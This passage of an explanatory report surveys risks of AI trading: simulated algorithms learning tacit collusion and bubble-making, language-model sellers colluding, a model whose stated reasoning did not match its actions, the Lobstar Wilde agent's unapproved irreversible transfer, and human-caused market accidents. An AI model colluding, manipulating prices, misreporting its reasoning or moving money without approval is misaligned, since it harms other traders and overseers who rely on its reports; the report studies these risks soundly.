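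In this setting, the algorithms captured about 75% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made, putting their profits about 10% above the competitive level. To check the mechanism, Dou and colleagues disturbed the price after training. A tiny disturbance had no effect on later trading. Three larger ones, of very different sizes, all led to a similar burst of aggressive trading in the next period and a weaker one in the period after. When Dou and colleagues removed the last price from the algorithms' inputs, the extra profit disappeared, which is strong evidence that the algorithms were using the price to monitor each other.

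### Collusion by learned caution

Noise makes the last price useless for monitoring, but the algorithms still ended up trading too cautiously because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose, ignoring future profit, that a bold order earns 50.5 on average and a cautious one earns 50, and that the algorithm has estimated both correctly. Then noise traders happen to buy at the same time as the algorithm, and the bold order loses 50. With a learning rate α of 0.01, the algorithm lowers its estimate for the bold order to 49.5. This is below its estimate for the cautious order, so it stops choosing the bold one and rarely gets the chance to correct the mistake.

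If equally good luck had earned it 151 instead, the estimate would have risen to 51.5. The algorithm would then have kept placing bold orders, and their average results would have brought the estimate back down. Only bad luck therefore has a lasting effect. The effect is larger for bold orders because noise affects them more. Dou and colleagues call this *over-pruning* and nickname it "artificial stupidity". The algorithms don't punish anyone here. When Dou and colleagues forced one algorithm to trade aggressively, the other lost money and kept trading as before.

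The conditions for each route are as follows:

| | Little noise trading | Much noise trading |
|---|---|---|
| Many information-insensitive investors | Punishment | Learned caution |
| Few information-insensitive investors | Learned caution | Learned caution |

When there are few information-insensitive investors, the market maker concentrates on working out the asset's true value from the orders it receives. The speculators then have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and random orders account for most of the price movement.

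Extra profits were highest when noise was very low or very high. They fell as the number of speculators grew from two to nine, except at the smallest numbers in the low-noise market. Putting more weight on future profit in the algorithms strengthened punishment but had almost no effect on learned caution, as one would expect if only punishment depends on a threat.

The extra profit from collusion comes from other traders. In the low-noise market, each speculator earned about 54 per period and the information-insensitive investors lost about 108. These investors would have lost most of that money to competing speculators too, since profits were only about 10% above the competitive level. Collusion also made prices less accurate, because speculators reveal less of what they know when they trade cautiously.

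### Slow learners and similar algorithms

Critics doubt that these results apply to the algorithms firms use. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of research on companies that set product prices by algorithm, finds little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in such pricing. It also describes work in which Q-learning algorithms that explored enough didn't collude. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that the experiments usually give every firm the same type of algorithm. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites Abada and Lambin, who attribute the apparent collusion to imperfect exploration rather than to sophisticated algorithms.

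Another problem is that the algorithms of Dou and colleagues took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. If a period lasted one second and the market never closed, that would be between eight months and about 1,600 years. If each period were a trading day with a new contract, even the fastest case would take nearly 80,000 years.

Dou and colleagues agree that learning this way in a live market is impractical. They respond that firms train algorithms in simulated markets before using them, and that hedge funds often do this. But an algorithm trained in one simulator will then trade against rivals trained in others. Both *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* describe an experiment on product prices in which collusion broke down when the algorithms moved from their training environment to the market.

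The other objections have better replies. Dou and colleagues found collusion across a broad range of learning rates and exploration schedules, and also tried giving the speculators different learning rates. A longer memory strengthened collusion by punishment, so their simple algorithms may understate it. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested modern neural-network learners and found that in some runs they learned to collude on product prices faster than Q-learning did. The evidence is still weakest on the similarity of the algorithms, because two Q-learners with different learning rates are much more alike than the trading programs of two rival firms.

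Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because Dou and colleagues themselves say there is no agreement, communication or intent. This is partly a dispute about terms, since the other traders lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called. But the distinction between punishment and learned caution matters. Dou and colleagues accept that learned caution might not count as collusion under a stricter definition used in earlier research. A regulator could also look for punishment in trading records, whereas learned caution would look like ordinary careful trading.

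*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) argues that experiments with algorithms are more reliable than experiments with people, because an algorithm does not distinguish a laboratory from a real market. That is true of the algorithm, but a laboratory market differs from a real one, and the results depend heavily on the market.

In the low-noise experiments, the noise traders' orders had a standard deviation of 0.1 shares, while each speculator typically traded around a hundred. Punishment remained the main route to collusion only while that standard deviation was below about 3. Collusion through punishment therefore needs a market in which a few informed firms do almost all of the unpredictable trading. A thinly traded asset might come close, but a major share or currency would not.

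### Planning ahead to create bubbles

Goldstein calls the method in these experiments "reactive" because the algorithms only respond to past results. In a follow-up with Dou and Ji, the algorithms also contain a planning module that anticipates how today's trades will affect later prices. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a market where some investors chase price trends. When these investors respond strongly to recent price changes, the algorithms learn to trade in the same direction, exaggerate a price rise or fall, and then unwind their positions together at the trend-followers' expense.

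Collusion on a bubble is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion. Once the bubble is large, each algorithm has an incentive to exit before the others. If no bubble forms, the algorithms have little profit to lose, so the threat of punishment is weak. They still learned to coordinate without communicating, through a more complicated set of price triggers.

The condition is similar to the one in Mizuta's study, since both markets contain traders who follow price changes. But only Mizuta's study used evolutionary search, and the strategy it produced did not need a partner.

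### Language-model traders

Language models don't need millions of rounds of practice, so the objection about slow learning doesn't apply to them. According to the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), GPT-4 agents given the task of setting product prices quickly raised them above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions moved prices up or down.

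*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) placed language-model sellers in a continuous double auction, the system most stock exchanges use, in which buyers and sellers can post offers at any time. Sellers colluded much more when they could message one another. They also colluded more under pressure from an authority figure, and less under regulatory oversight. Collusion through messages is a different problem from the one Dou and colleagues studied, because their algorithms could only observe prices. A firm could reduce this kind of collusion by preventing its agents from contacting competitors.

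One experiment in the survey comes closer to automated refinement. Software automatically optimised the instructions given to the agents, much as AlgoEvolve rewrites its own prompts. The agents settled into stable tacit collusion near the price a monopolist would charge, and the strategy also worked in markets not used in the optimisation. This suggests that a search can find collusive instructions when it scores them in a market that reacts. The agents were selling products, though, and the search changed their instructions rather than the code of a trading program.

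High prices alone don't prove that language models are colluding. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) repeated a classic experiment from 1962, in which human buyers and sellers trade in a double auction and reliably end up near the competitive price. None of three groups of language-model traders, from two providers, fully reached that price, though the smallest model came closest. In every round, the models' prices varied far more than those of human traders. If language models miss the competitive price even without colluding, researchers need to measure by how much before they attribute high prices to collusion.

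Reading the models' reasoning doesn't reliably show whether they are colluding either. In one comparison the survey describes, the most collusive model openly said it meant to cooperate, but its stated reasoning didn't match what it did. The model whose reasoning was most faithful still kept prices above the competitive level.

Language models could also harm markets without coordinating. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that markets can work well with naive traders as long as their mistakes are independent. Traders built on the same model, or trained on similar data, may all make the same mistake at once. Evolved programs may do the same if several owners use the same language model to write them.

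### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), as quoted by Treasury Today, says trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and then "take actions actively to increase the likelihood of such events". News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit* adds that the programs might exploit other trading firms' weaknesses in a way that triggers or amplifies large moves in share or bond prices.

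The simulations support part of this. Mizuta's evolved trader learned to move a price for profit, and the planning algorithms created and exploited bubbles. Both harmed other traders, though nobody had instructed them to. The bubbles ended in sharp reversals, the closest any of these experiments came to deliberate market stress.

However, each of these simulations contains a single asset. None includes firms that can fail, lenders that demand their money back or losses that spread from one market to another, so none could show a program learning to cause a crisis. The Bank's scenario also requires the program to learn the connection between its own actions and a rare event. The Q-learning algorithms tried each order size at random more than a million times before they stopped exploring, whereas history contains only a handful of financial crises. A program backtested on those crises can learn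 that they are profitable for certain positions, but not how to cause one. It could learn how to cause one from a simulator that produced crises frequently.

According to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, the Bank wrote in April 2026 that it was analysing scenarios for how AI might affect the economy, financial markets and the stability of the financial system. This analysis could show how much damage a crisis would do, but finding out whether a program would learn to start one would take a different kind of experiment.

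### From simulated markets to real ones

Nobody has yet confirmed any of this learned behaviour in a real market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* notes that few studies observe agents trading together live. Goldstein says one reason is that researchers have no data on which firms use which algorithms. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that the behaviour isn't happening.

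Manipulation is the more plausible danger for evolved programs. It needs only one program, a score that includes the profit from moving prices, and other traders who respond predictably, as trend followers in real markets do. Moving the price of a major currency would be hard for a small program, but it might be able to move the price of a thinly traded share or cryptocurrency.

Collusion is harder to transfer to a search that scores programs on recorded prices, because the rival's trades are already fixed and the search can't learn to punish them. Learned caution probably doesn't carry over either. A Q-learning algorithm corrects lucky estimates by repeating the action, but a search that tests each program once on the same data never corrects them, so it tends to keep bold programs that were lucky. The experiment with optimised instructions suggests that a search in a responsive market could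 produce collusion, but none of these studies tests that with evolved trading programs.

A careful owner might switch from replayed prices to a simulator in which other traders respond, to estimate the cost of large orders more realistically. But the search could then also discover manipulation. If the simulated traders are easier to mislead than real ones, the winning program may lose money in real trading, but it will still place manipulative orders.

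## Accidents in real markets

Simulations leave out the servers, limits and staff around a real firm's trading program, and some of the worst accidents began with these. As far as is publicly known, people wrote or changed the programs that investigators blamed, so these cases are not direct evidence about automated refinement. However, they show how quickly trading software can do damage and why the people in charge may fail to stop it.

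### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its software made millions of unintended trades, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, described the incident in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

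The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It included an old feature called Power Peg. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, Power Peg sent out small orders while a counter added up the shares bought, and it stopped when the counter reached 1,000. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. If anything switched the feature on again, it would keep trading after the customer's order was complete.

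In July 2012, Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The new code was supposed to replace an old feature called Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no flag that had once activated that feature. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, so setting the flag to "yes" still activated Power Peg on that server.

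The scheme started on 1 August. Seven servers handled its orders correctly, but the eighth turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others.

In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all the trades during that period, and the price moved by more than 10%. Some of the other people trading those stocks got a worse price than they otherwise would have, and some got a better one.

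### Why Knight's staff didn't stop it

Knight had a warning before the market opened. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not set up these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began at 9:30, a simple comparison of incoming and outgoing orders would have revealed the problem, but the program had no such check. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this on. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. Senior staff saw the account filling up on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits or raise alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so the staff couldn't quickly tell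 where the new ones came from.

Staff then tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This rollback, a natural response to a bad update, activated Power Peg on those servers as well. Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system.

The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the accident. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under a rule about brokers' access to markets (SEC, 2013). Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set live prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send out bad orders.

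The SEC's account contains no sign that automated refinement produced any of this code, but a search could create similar conditions. Allen and Karjalainen found that evolved trading rules are full of redundant material. Removing code that never runs during a backtest doesn't improve the score, so the search may leave it in place, and a later edit could activate it. The failed repair is also relevant to programs that are rewritten while they trade. Their owners would probably plan to restore the previous version if a new one malfunctioned, but that is safe only if the rest of the system still works with the old version.

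Automation would have helped prevent the original mistake, since software that copies code to eight servers is unlikely to skip one. But it also makes updates more frequent, and a firm that installs a new program every trading day has about 250 chances a year for something to go wrong. An automatic limit on the firm's total position would have helped regardless of whether a person or a program wrote the code. Knight added an average of almost $150 million of unwanted positions a minute, so at an even pace a $150 million limit would have stopped it in about a minute.

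### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Knight's program was broken. The program that official investigators blamed for starting the flash crash did what its user had told it to do.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, with the market already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their joint findings on the crash in September 2010 (CFTC, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*), and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the main passages.

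A program that follows a rule like this can speed up its own selling. Suppose the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders buy some of those and quickly resell them to each other, volume might rise to 30,000. The program then sells 2,700, even though no new investors have arrived to buy and hold the contracts.

By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts and the E-mini had fallen by about 5%. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its earlier level.

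Many individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from small investors' orders, including automatic instructions to sell if the price fell.

### How the fast traders reacted

Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified the account behind each E-mini trade to separate high-frequency traders, who trade a great deal but rarely hold much for long, from slower market makers. As a group, the high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Other traders absorbed most of the excess selling. They probably bought futures while selling the underlying shares, which would have spread the fall to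 the share market.

During the fall, the high-frequency traders' holdings changed with the price much as they had on the previous three days. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price dropped further. In an early draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders hadn't triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile. The published paper avoids claims about cause. The traders could have behaved as usual and still made prices more volatile, because quickly selling unwanted holdings may be harmless on a normal day but harmful when there are few buyers.

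This is a problem for anyone who tests programs one at a time. The market changed during the crash, but the fast traders' programs behaved as they had on the previous three days, so they could have passed a test on those days.

### Who was to blame?

The press identified the seller as Waddell & Reed. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company defended its trades, saying that the market could normally absorb that amount easily and that the price had risen during part of the sale. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-mini trades, also disputed the official account, noting that the seller did more than half of its trading while the price was recovering and made less than 5% of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall.

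These figures are consistent with the official ones, since 35,000 contracts is a little under half of 75,000. But the 5% figure understates the program's importance because it compares the program's sales with every sale in the market, including contracts that fast traders were passing back and forth. Kirilenko and colleagues also found that long-term investors sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought between 2:32 and the pause. The program sold about 35,000 in the same period, so without it the other long-term investors' orders would have roughly balanced, assuming they had traded in the same way.

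Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, estimated how much a sale of this size should lower the price. Conventional methods gave 0.03% and their own gave 0.61%, but the price actually fell 5.12%. They suspect that the speed of the sale made the difference. By their estimate, sales this large should happen several times a year, but usually more slowly and without a crash. If they are right, the size of the order mattered less than the fact that the program sold without regard to price or time.

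Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, may also have contributed to the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. He was *spoofing* the E-mini that day, which means placing orders he intended to cancel in order to mislead other traders. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program placed 20–29% of all the sell orders waiting in the market. It changed its orders more than 81,000 times to keep them away from the current price, and only 81 contracts traded. Sarao admitted that he had contributed to the imbalance between sell and buy orders. However, his program cancelled the orders at 2:40 p.m., five minutes before the price reached its lowest point, and he manipulated the same market on at least eleven other days without causing a crash on that scale. His orders probably made the market more fragile, but they can't be the whole explanation.

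*The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) suggests that trading between linked markets broke down. Traders normally keep the E-mini's price close to the prices of funds and shares that follow the same index. When they stopped, the seller had to rely on buyers in the futures market alone.

A person chose the selling program's simple rule for one large sale, without automated refinement. Nobody has disclosed how the fast traders built their programs. An automated search could easily select a rule with the same weakness, because a backtest uses recorded volume, which doesn't rise when the program sells. The test would therefore omit the feedback between selling and volume.

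### August 2007 and crowding

In the second week of August 2007, several successful hedge funds that picked shares by computer reported record losses. One Goldman Sachs fund reportedly lost more than 30% in a week. Many of these funds were *market-neutral*, meaning they bought some shares and bet against others so that a general rise or fall in the market would have little effect on them.

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007*, suggest that one large fund or trading desk had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more cash. Its trades moved prices against other funds with similar positions, and the losses forced some of them to sell too. In a later paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) place a first burst of selling on 1 August, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until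 1 p.m. They think the losses grew after 8 August because firms that normally take the other side of trades temporarily withdrew.

This remains a hypothesis. Khandani and Lo worked from a database of hedge-fund returns and simulations of particular strategies, not from the funds' own trading records. Kyle and Obizhaeva left the episode out of their study of crashes because there were no hard data on the size of the sales.

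*Crowding* occurs when many investors hold similar positions. An example with invented figures shows why it is dangerous. Ten funds each have $100 million of their own money and have borrowed $400 million, so each holds $500 million of the same shares. Their lenders let each fund hold up to six times its own money in shares. Every $100 million of sales lowers the price by 1%.

One fund closes and sells everything, which lowers the price by 5%. Each of the other nine now holds $475 million of shares but has only $75 million of its own money left. Its lender allows holdings of six times that, or $450 million, so each fund must sell $25 million. Together they sell $225 million, which lowers the price again and forces them to sell about $455 million more, and then about $800 million. The sales keep growing even though each fund stays within its lender's limit.

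If only one other fund had owned those shares, it would have had to sell $25 million, then about $6 million, then about $1 million, and the selling would have died out. The two cases differ only in how much the funds' holdings overlap, which no fund can find out by testing its own program.

### Would searches make crowding worse?

Rival firms' automated searches may arrive at similar strategies, as separate searches did both in the dollar–mark experiment and in Gencay's repeated runs. Rival firms would have less in common than those searches did, but many of them buy the same price histories, aim for similar measures of profit and could use the same language model to write their programs.

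Recent data can also make a crowded strategy look better than it is. As more funds adopt a strategy, they buy the shares it favours and push up their prices. This improves the strategy's recent record, so a search on that data is more likely to select it. The gains can reverse when those funds sell.

Automatic deployment can also cause firms to sell together, even when no lender forces them to. Suppose many firms rerun their searches every week on the latest prices. After a bad week for a popular strategy, its score falls at every firm, and a different program may rank first. The firms would then all sell their old positions at about the same time. People also abandon losing strategies, but they tend to disagree about when.

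However, searches don't always converge, as the dollar–yen rules showed. Crowding could fall if each firm's search found something unusual in its own data. The funds of 2007 had overlapping positions without language models, so the fair comparison for automated searches is with human researchers who read the same papers and hire from the same firms.

The existing experiments each come from a single team, which makes the winning programs more likely to take similar positions. They justify concern about similar searches but don't show that automated refinement as a whole would make crowding worse. To test that directly, several teams could run independent searches, each with its own software and choice of score, and then compare the winning programs' positions during a market fall.

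### Two Sigma's unreviewed settings

The closest known case to unreviewed changes in trading software occurred at Two Sigma, a New York investment firm that trades with computer models. In January 2025, the SEC found that employees had been able to change the models' parameters, the adjustable numbers that govern their forecasts, without adequate control. Staff had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but the firm didn't fix it until August 2023.

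An employee of Two Sigma made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen of the firm's models. According to the SEC, these changes weakened settings meant to keep the models' forecasts different from one another. Two Sigma made investments it would not otherwise have made, and some clients earned less as a result. The firm repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

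In September 2025, prosecutors charged the employee, Jian Wu, with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. According to the law firm Foley, the indictment alleges that after Two Sigma discovered the tampering, Wu changed the parameters again to hide it. The SEC's findings against the firm don't settle these allegations.

A person made these changes, not a search, but the case shows that a code review can miss a harmful change if the settings are stored elsewhere. Settings can matter a great deal, as they did when Kvasiuk and colleagues retuned the Bitcoin program.

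The case also shows how long such a change can go unnoticed. Two Sigma's altered models kept making plausible trades, while Knight's trades were so abnormal that staff saw trouble within minutes, even though they didn't understand it. An investor whose fund earns a little less than it should can't tell what it would have earned with the original settings.

Automated refinement makes harmful changes harder to notice, because the search is supposed to produce new settings and nobody has to authorise them. However, a search can record every version, and it has no financial motive to hide its changes, whereas Wu allegedly changed the models again to hide the first changes. The record is useful only if the search cannot edit it and somebody compares the versions.

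### An agent that gave away its tokens

Well-documented accidents with autonomous trading agents are scarce, and the best-known one wasn't a trade. In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, created an agent called Lobstar Wilde. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Pash gave it $50,000 in the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to turn that into $1 million. Strangers then created a token with the agent's name and gave the agent 5% of the supply.

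On 22 February, an X user asked the agent for 4 SOL to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent's instructions had included "make no mistakes", according to Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), but it sent the user all of its Lobstar tokens. The intended gift was 52,439 tokens and the actual one was about 52,439,000, according to Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*.

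The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. Finder, ForkLog and Finance Magnates all give about $250,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, gives $441,000. The recipient could reportedly sell only about $40,000 worth because there were too few buyers. The $50,000 of trading money was separate from the tokens.

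None of these accounts mentions a search that was rewriting the agent's program. The accident is relevant here because the agent could make an irreversible payment that no person had approved. A cap on the size of a single transfer would have stopped the payment, just as an automatic position limit would have reduced Knight's losses. Neither safeguard requires anyone to understand the program.

### What the lack of a known case proves

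No major market accident is publicly known to have come from an automatically refined program. This is some evidence that such programs don't regularly cause disasters as large as Knight's, since outsiders would probably have noticed those, even if they didn't know the cause.

The accident record is weak evidence of how risky each program is, because nobody outside the trading firms knows how many of these programs trade without review. Suppose that 100 of them had each run for a year without a major accident. If the true accident rate were 3% a year, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none. With ten programs, the chance would be 74%.

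Secrecy also hides smaller accidents and the origin of the programs involved. Knight's 2011 loss from the test data appears in the SEC's order only because the firm had a much larger accident the following year. When the CFTC charged Sarao, almost five years after the flash crash, CME Group (2015) explained that the law prohibited it from releasing information about an individual's trading. Kirilenko and colleagues had to combine accounts into broad categories before publishing their results. Even a complete trading record would not show whether a person or an automated search had written a program.

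Private investors' losses may be even harder to trace. Finder reviewed the terms of five companies that offer trading agents to the public, including Robinhood and Coinbase, and found that all five leave the risk of a bad investment decision with the customer. Robinhood does not supervise or audit the agents its customers connect. A customer who loses money this way may have nobody to claim it from, and regulators may never learn of the loss.

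Backtest overfitting would be especially easy to miss. A program that passed its tests by luck and then loses money looks like any other disappointing investment, and its owner will probably switch it off. Such losses are therefore the least likely to appear in a list of accidents, even though theory and experiments suggest they are the most common kind.

| Case | Cause | What carries over to automated refinement | What does not |
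|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | An incomplete update revived old code, and no automatic limit stopped it | Unused code can become active, and restoring an old version can make things worse | Software is unlikely to forget a server |
| Flash crash, 2010 | A large sale ignored price and time when buyers were scarce (its share of the blame is disputed) | A backtest can miss feedback between a program and the market | A person chose this rule for a single sale |
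| Quant funds, 2007 | Probably a forced sale that spread through similar portfolios | Similar searches may choose similar positions | Lenders can force sales however a fund writes its programs |
| Two Sigma, to 2023 | An employee could change model settings without adequate control | Harmful settings can go unnoticed for a long time | A person made the changes and allegedly hid them |
| Lobstar Wilde, 2026 | An agent sent about a thousand times the intended gift | Software that controls money can make irreversible mistakes | It was a gift, not a trade, with no reported search |

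## Automated refinement with real money

Trading firms are secretive, but a few have described how they automated their programs. The most complete account is of Sentient Investment Management, a San Francisco hedge fund that used evolutionary search from late 2016 to 2018, before language models could write useful code.

### Sentient's "genes"

The fund's parent company, Sentient Technologies, spent nearly ten years on its trading system. According to Gulf News, the system used thousands of computers to create trillions of simulated traders, which the company called "genes". It backtested them and combined the profitable ones to make more. After a few days, this process produced an acceptable gene, which then traded real money.

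Sentient's employees chose the target return, the level of risk and the time horizon. Two people watched the trades and could shut the system down with what co-founder Babak Hodjat called a "red button". Nothing in the account suggests that anyone approved individual genes, so Sentient was probably using automatic deployment. The system evolved by itself as it gained experience. If that experience included profits from real trades, Sentient came close to live rewriting, but the company disclosed too little to tell.

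Hodjat defended the arrangement by saying that people are biased and make mistakes, so relying on their intuition was "scarier" than relying on data. But a search this large can mistake luck for ability. The software could run through 1,800 trading days in a few minutes. If a trillion independent programs with no ability each traded for 1,800 days, the best would have a Sharpe ratio of about 2.7. Sentient's genes were far from independent because they descended from one another, and the company didn't say how it corrected for luck.

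At least one analyst at the company couldn't explain the system's results, even after reviewing its trades. Chen Chen, a former employee, was an analyst there in August 2011, when the company was already trading its own money and Standard & Poor's cut the credit rating of the United States for the first time. Chen reviewed that day's trades and found that the system had made money while the market was in turmoil, though a single good day is no evidence of skill. Chen was surprised, because there had been no such downgrade before, and wondered how the system had made its decisions.

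Bloomberg's *AI Hedge Fund Is Said to Liquidate After Less Than Two Years* reported in 2018 that Sentient was closing its fund. The fund managed less than $100 million, had gained 4% in 2017 and had made nothing so far in 2018. An index of hedge funds that use AI gained an average of 10.5% a year from 2011 to 2017.

This record is disappointing but short. A strategy with a respectable true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 has about a one-in-five chance of doing no better than cash over two years. The fund's size may have mattered as much as its returns. A 2% annual fee, common among hedge funds, would have brought in less than $2 million, and the parent company had raised $143 million.

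No accident at Sentient is publicly known, which is mildly reassuring about automatic deployment under human supervision, at least for a fund that held many different American shares for days or weeks at a time. It is less reassuring about harm to the wider market, because the fund was so small. In an average minute, Knight Capital's faulty program took on unwanted positions worth more than all the money Sentient managed.

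### Aidyia and a fund that updates itself

Aidyia, a Hong Kong company founded in 2011, had similar ambitions. Before its launch, chief scientist Ben Goertzel told Wan in *Hong Kong start-up to bet millions on hedge fund* that it would start trading American shares with real money that June. Its software would predict price changes from past prices, company accounts, news and social media in several languages. Smithsonian Magazine's *Will AI Revolutionize Wall Street?* lists evolutionary computation among Aidyia's methods. Preqin's company profile, *Aidyia*, now describes the firm in the past tense and shows no funds under management, but gives no date or reason for its end. Without results or an explanation, Aidyia's disappearance provides almost no evidence about whether evolved programs are safe.

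XAI Asset Management trades with little human intervention, its chief executive, Aric Whitewood, told the newsletter *AI Street*. He said that the system revises its estimates of how markets behave as new data arrive, and that people rarely tune it. This sounds more like updating numbers within a fixed design than automated refinement, though it raises some of the same questions about supervision.

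### Alpha Arena

Contests are easier to examine than funds because their organisers publish the results. In the first season of Alpha Arena, the start-up Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies on a live exchange without human intervention. The contest began on 18 October 2025 and lasted 17 days.

Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes how software sent each model the latest prices and the state of its account every two or three minutes. The model could buy one of six cryptocurrencies, bet against it, hold a position or close it. It also chose the size of each trade and how much to borrow, and had to state in advance when it would get out.

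Alpha Arena was a test of autonomous trading, not automated refinement. The models only chose trades. They had no tools, so they couldn't write or test a program, and they couldn't change their own instructions. Nof1's staff had refined those instructions over many rounds before the contest started.

ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives these final balances:

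| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Together the models lost about $17,700 of their $60,000. Other reports give slightly different figures; Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*, for example, puts GPT-5's loss at more than 62%.

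The ranking is weak evidence of which model trades best. A trader with a true annualised Sharpe ratio of 1 has about a 41% chance of losing money over 17 days. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* reported that DeepSeek had $22,031 after nine days. Anyone who copied its trades from then until the end would have lost about half their money. Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck and listed the short test among the season's flaws.

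However, seventeen days is long enough to show how much risk the models took. In one trade that Nof1 published, Claude had an account worth about $10,300 and bought $67,000 of Bitcoin with borrowed money. The exchange would have forcibly closed the position if Bitcoin had fallen by about 4%. Claude had set an automatic exit that would have limited the loss to about $1,000, and the trade made roughly $1,800. Nof1 told the models to maximise profit and deliberately let them borrow heavily, so its rules partly explain the size of the losses.

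Nof1 then moved to American technology shares. The official part of this season began on 20 November 2025, according to a student paper, *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that eight models each entered four contests, with $10,000 per contest, and traded for two weeks. They lost about a third of the combined $320,000, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. The best result came from Grok 4.20 in the contest where the models could see their rivals' results. Grok made 158 trades, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same instructions.

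The models also traded differently from one another. Jay Azhang, Nof1's founder, said that Claude mostly bet on rising prices, Gemini would bet on falling ones, and Qwen would borrow heavily. This is weak evidence against the concern that AI traders will all behave alike, at least when they come from different companies.

By May 2026 the blog Flat Circle had tracked 11 such contests. Each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. A profitable winner means little. If eight models each had only a 30% chance of making money, and their results were independent, at least one would make money 94% of the time.

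Repeating the test in simulation gives a better idea of how much of a result is luck. Wang ran six models through three periods of the American stock market, 91 runs in all. Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. No run produced a statistically significant profit beyond what the agent's exposure to the market and to common investment styles would explain. The agents' choices were about as good as picking a random share from the same industry on the same day.

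Nof1's models date from 2025, and most of Wang's were small or mid-sized, so today's strongest models may trade better. In May 2026 Nof1 was preparing a second season in which models could search the web, think for longer and take several steps before trading. These changes would bring the contest closer to automated refinement only if the models could also write strategies, test them and use them to replace their existing ones.

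### What surveys count

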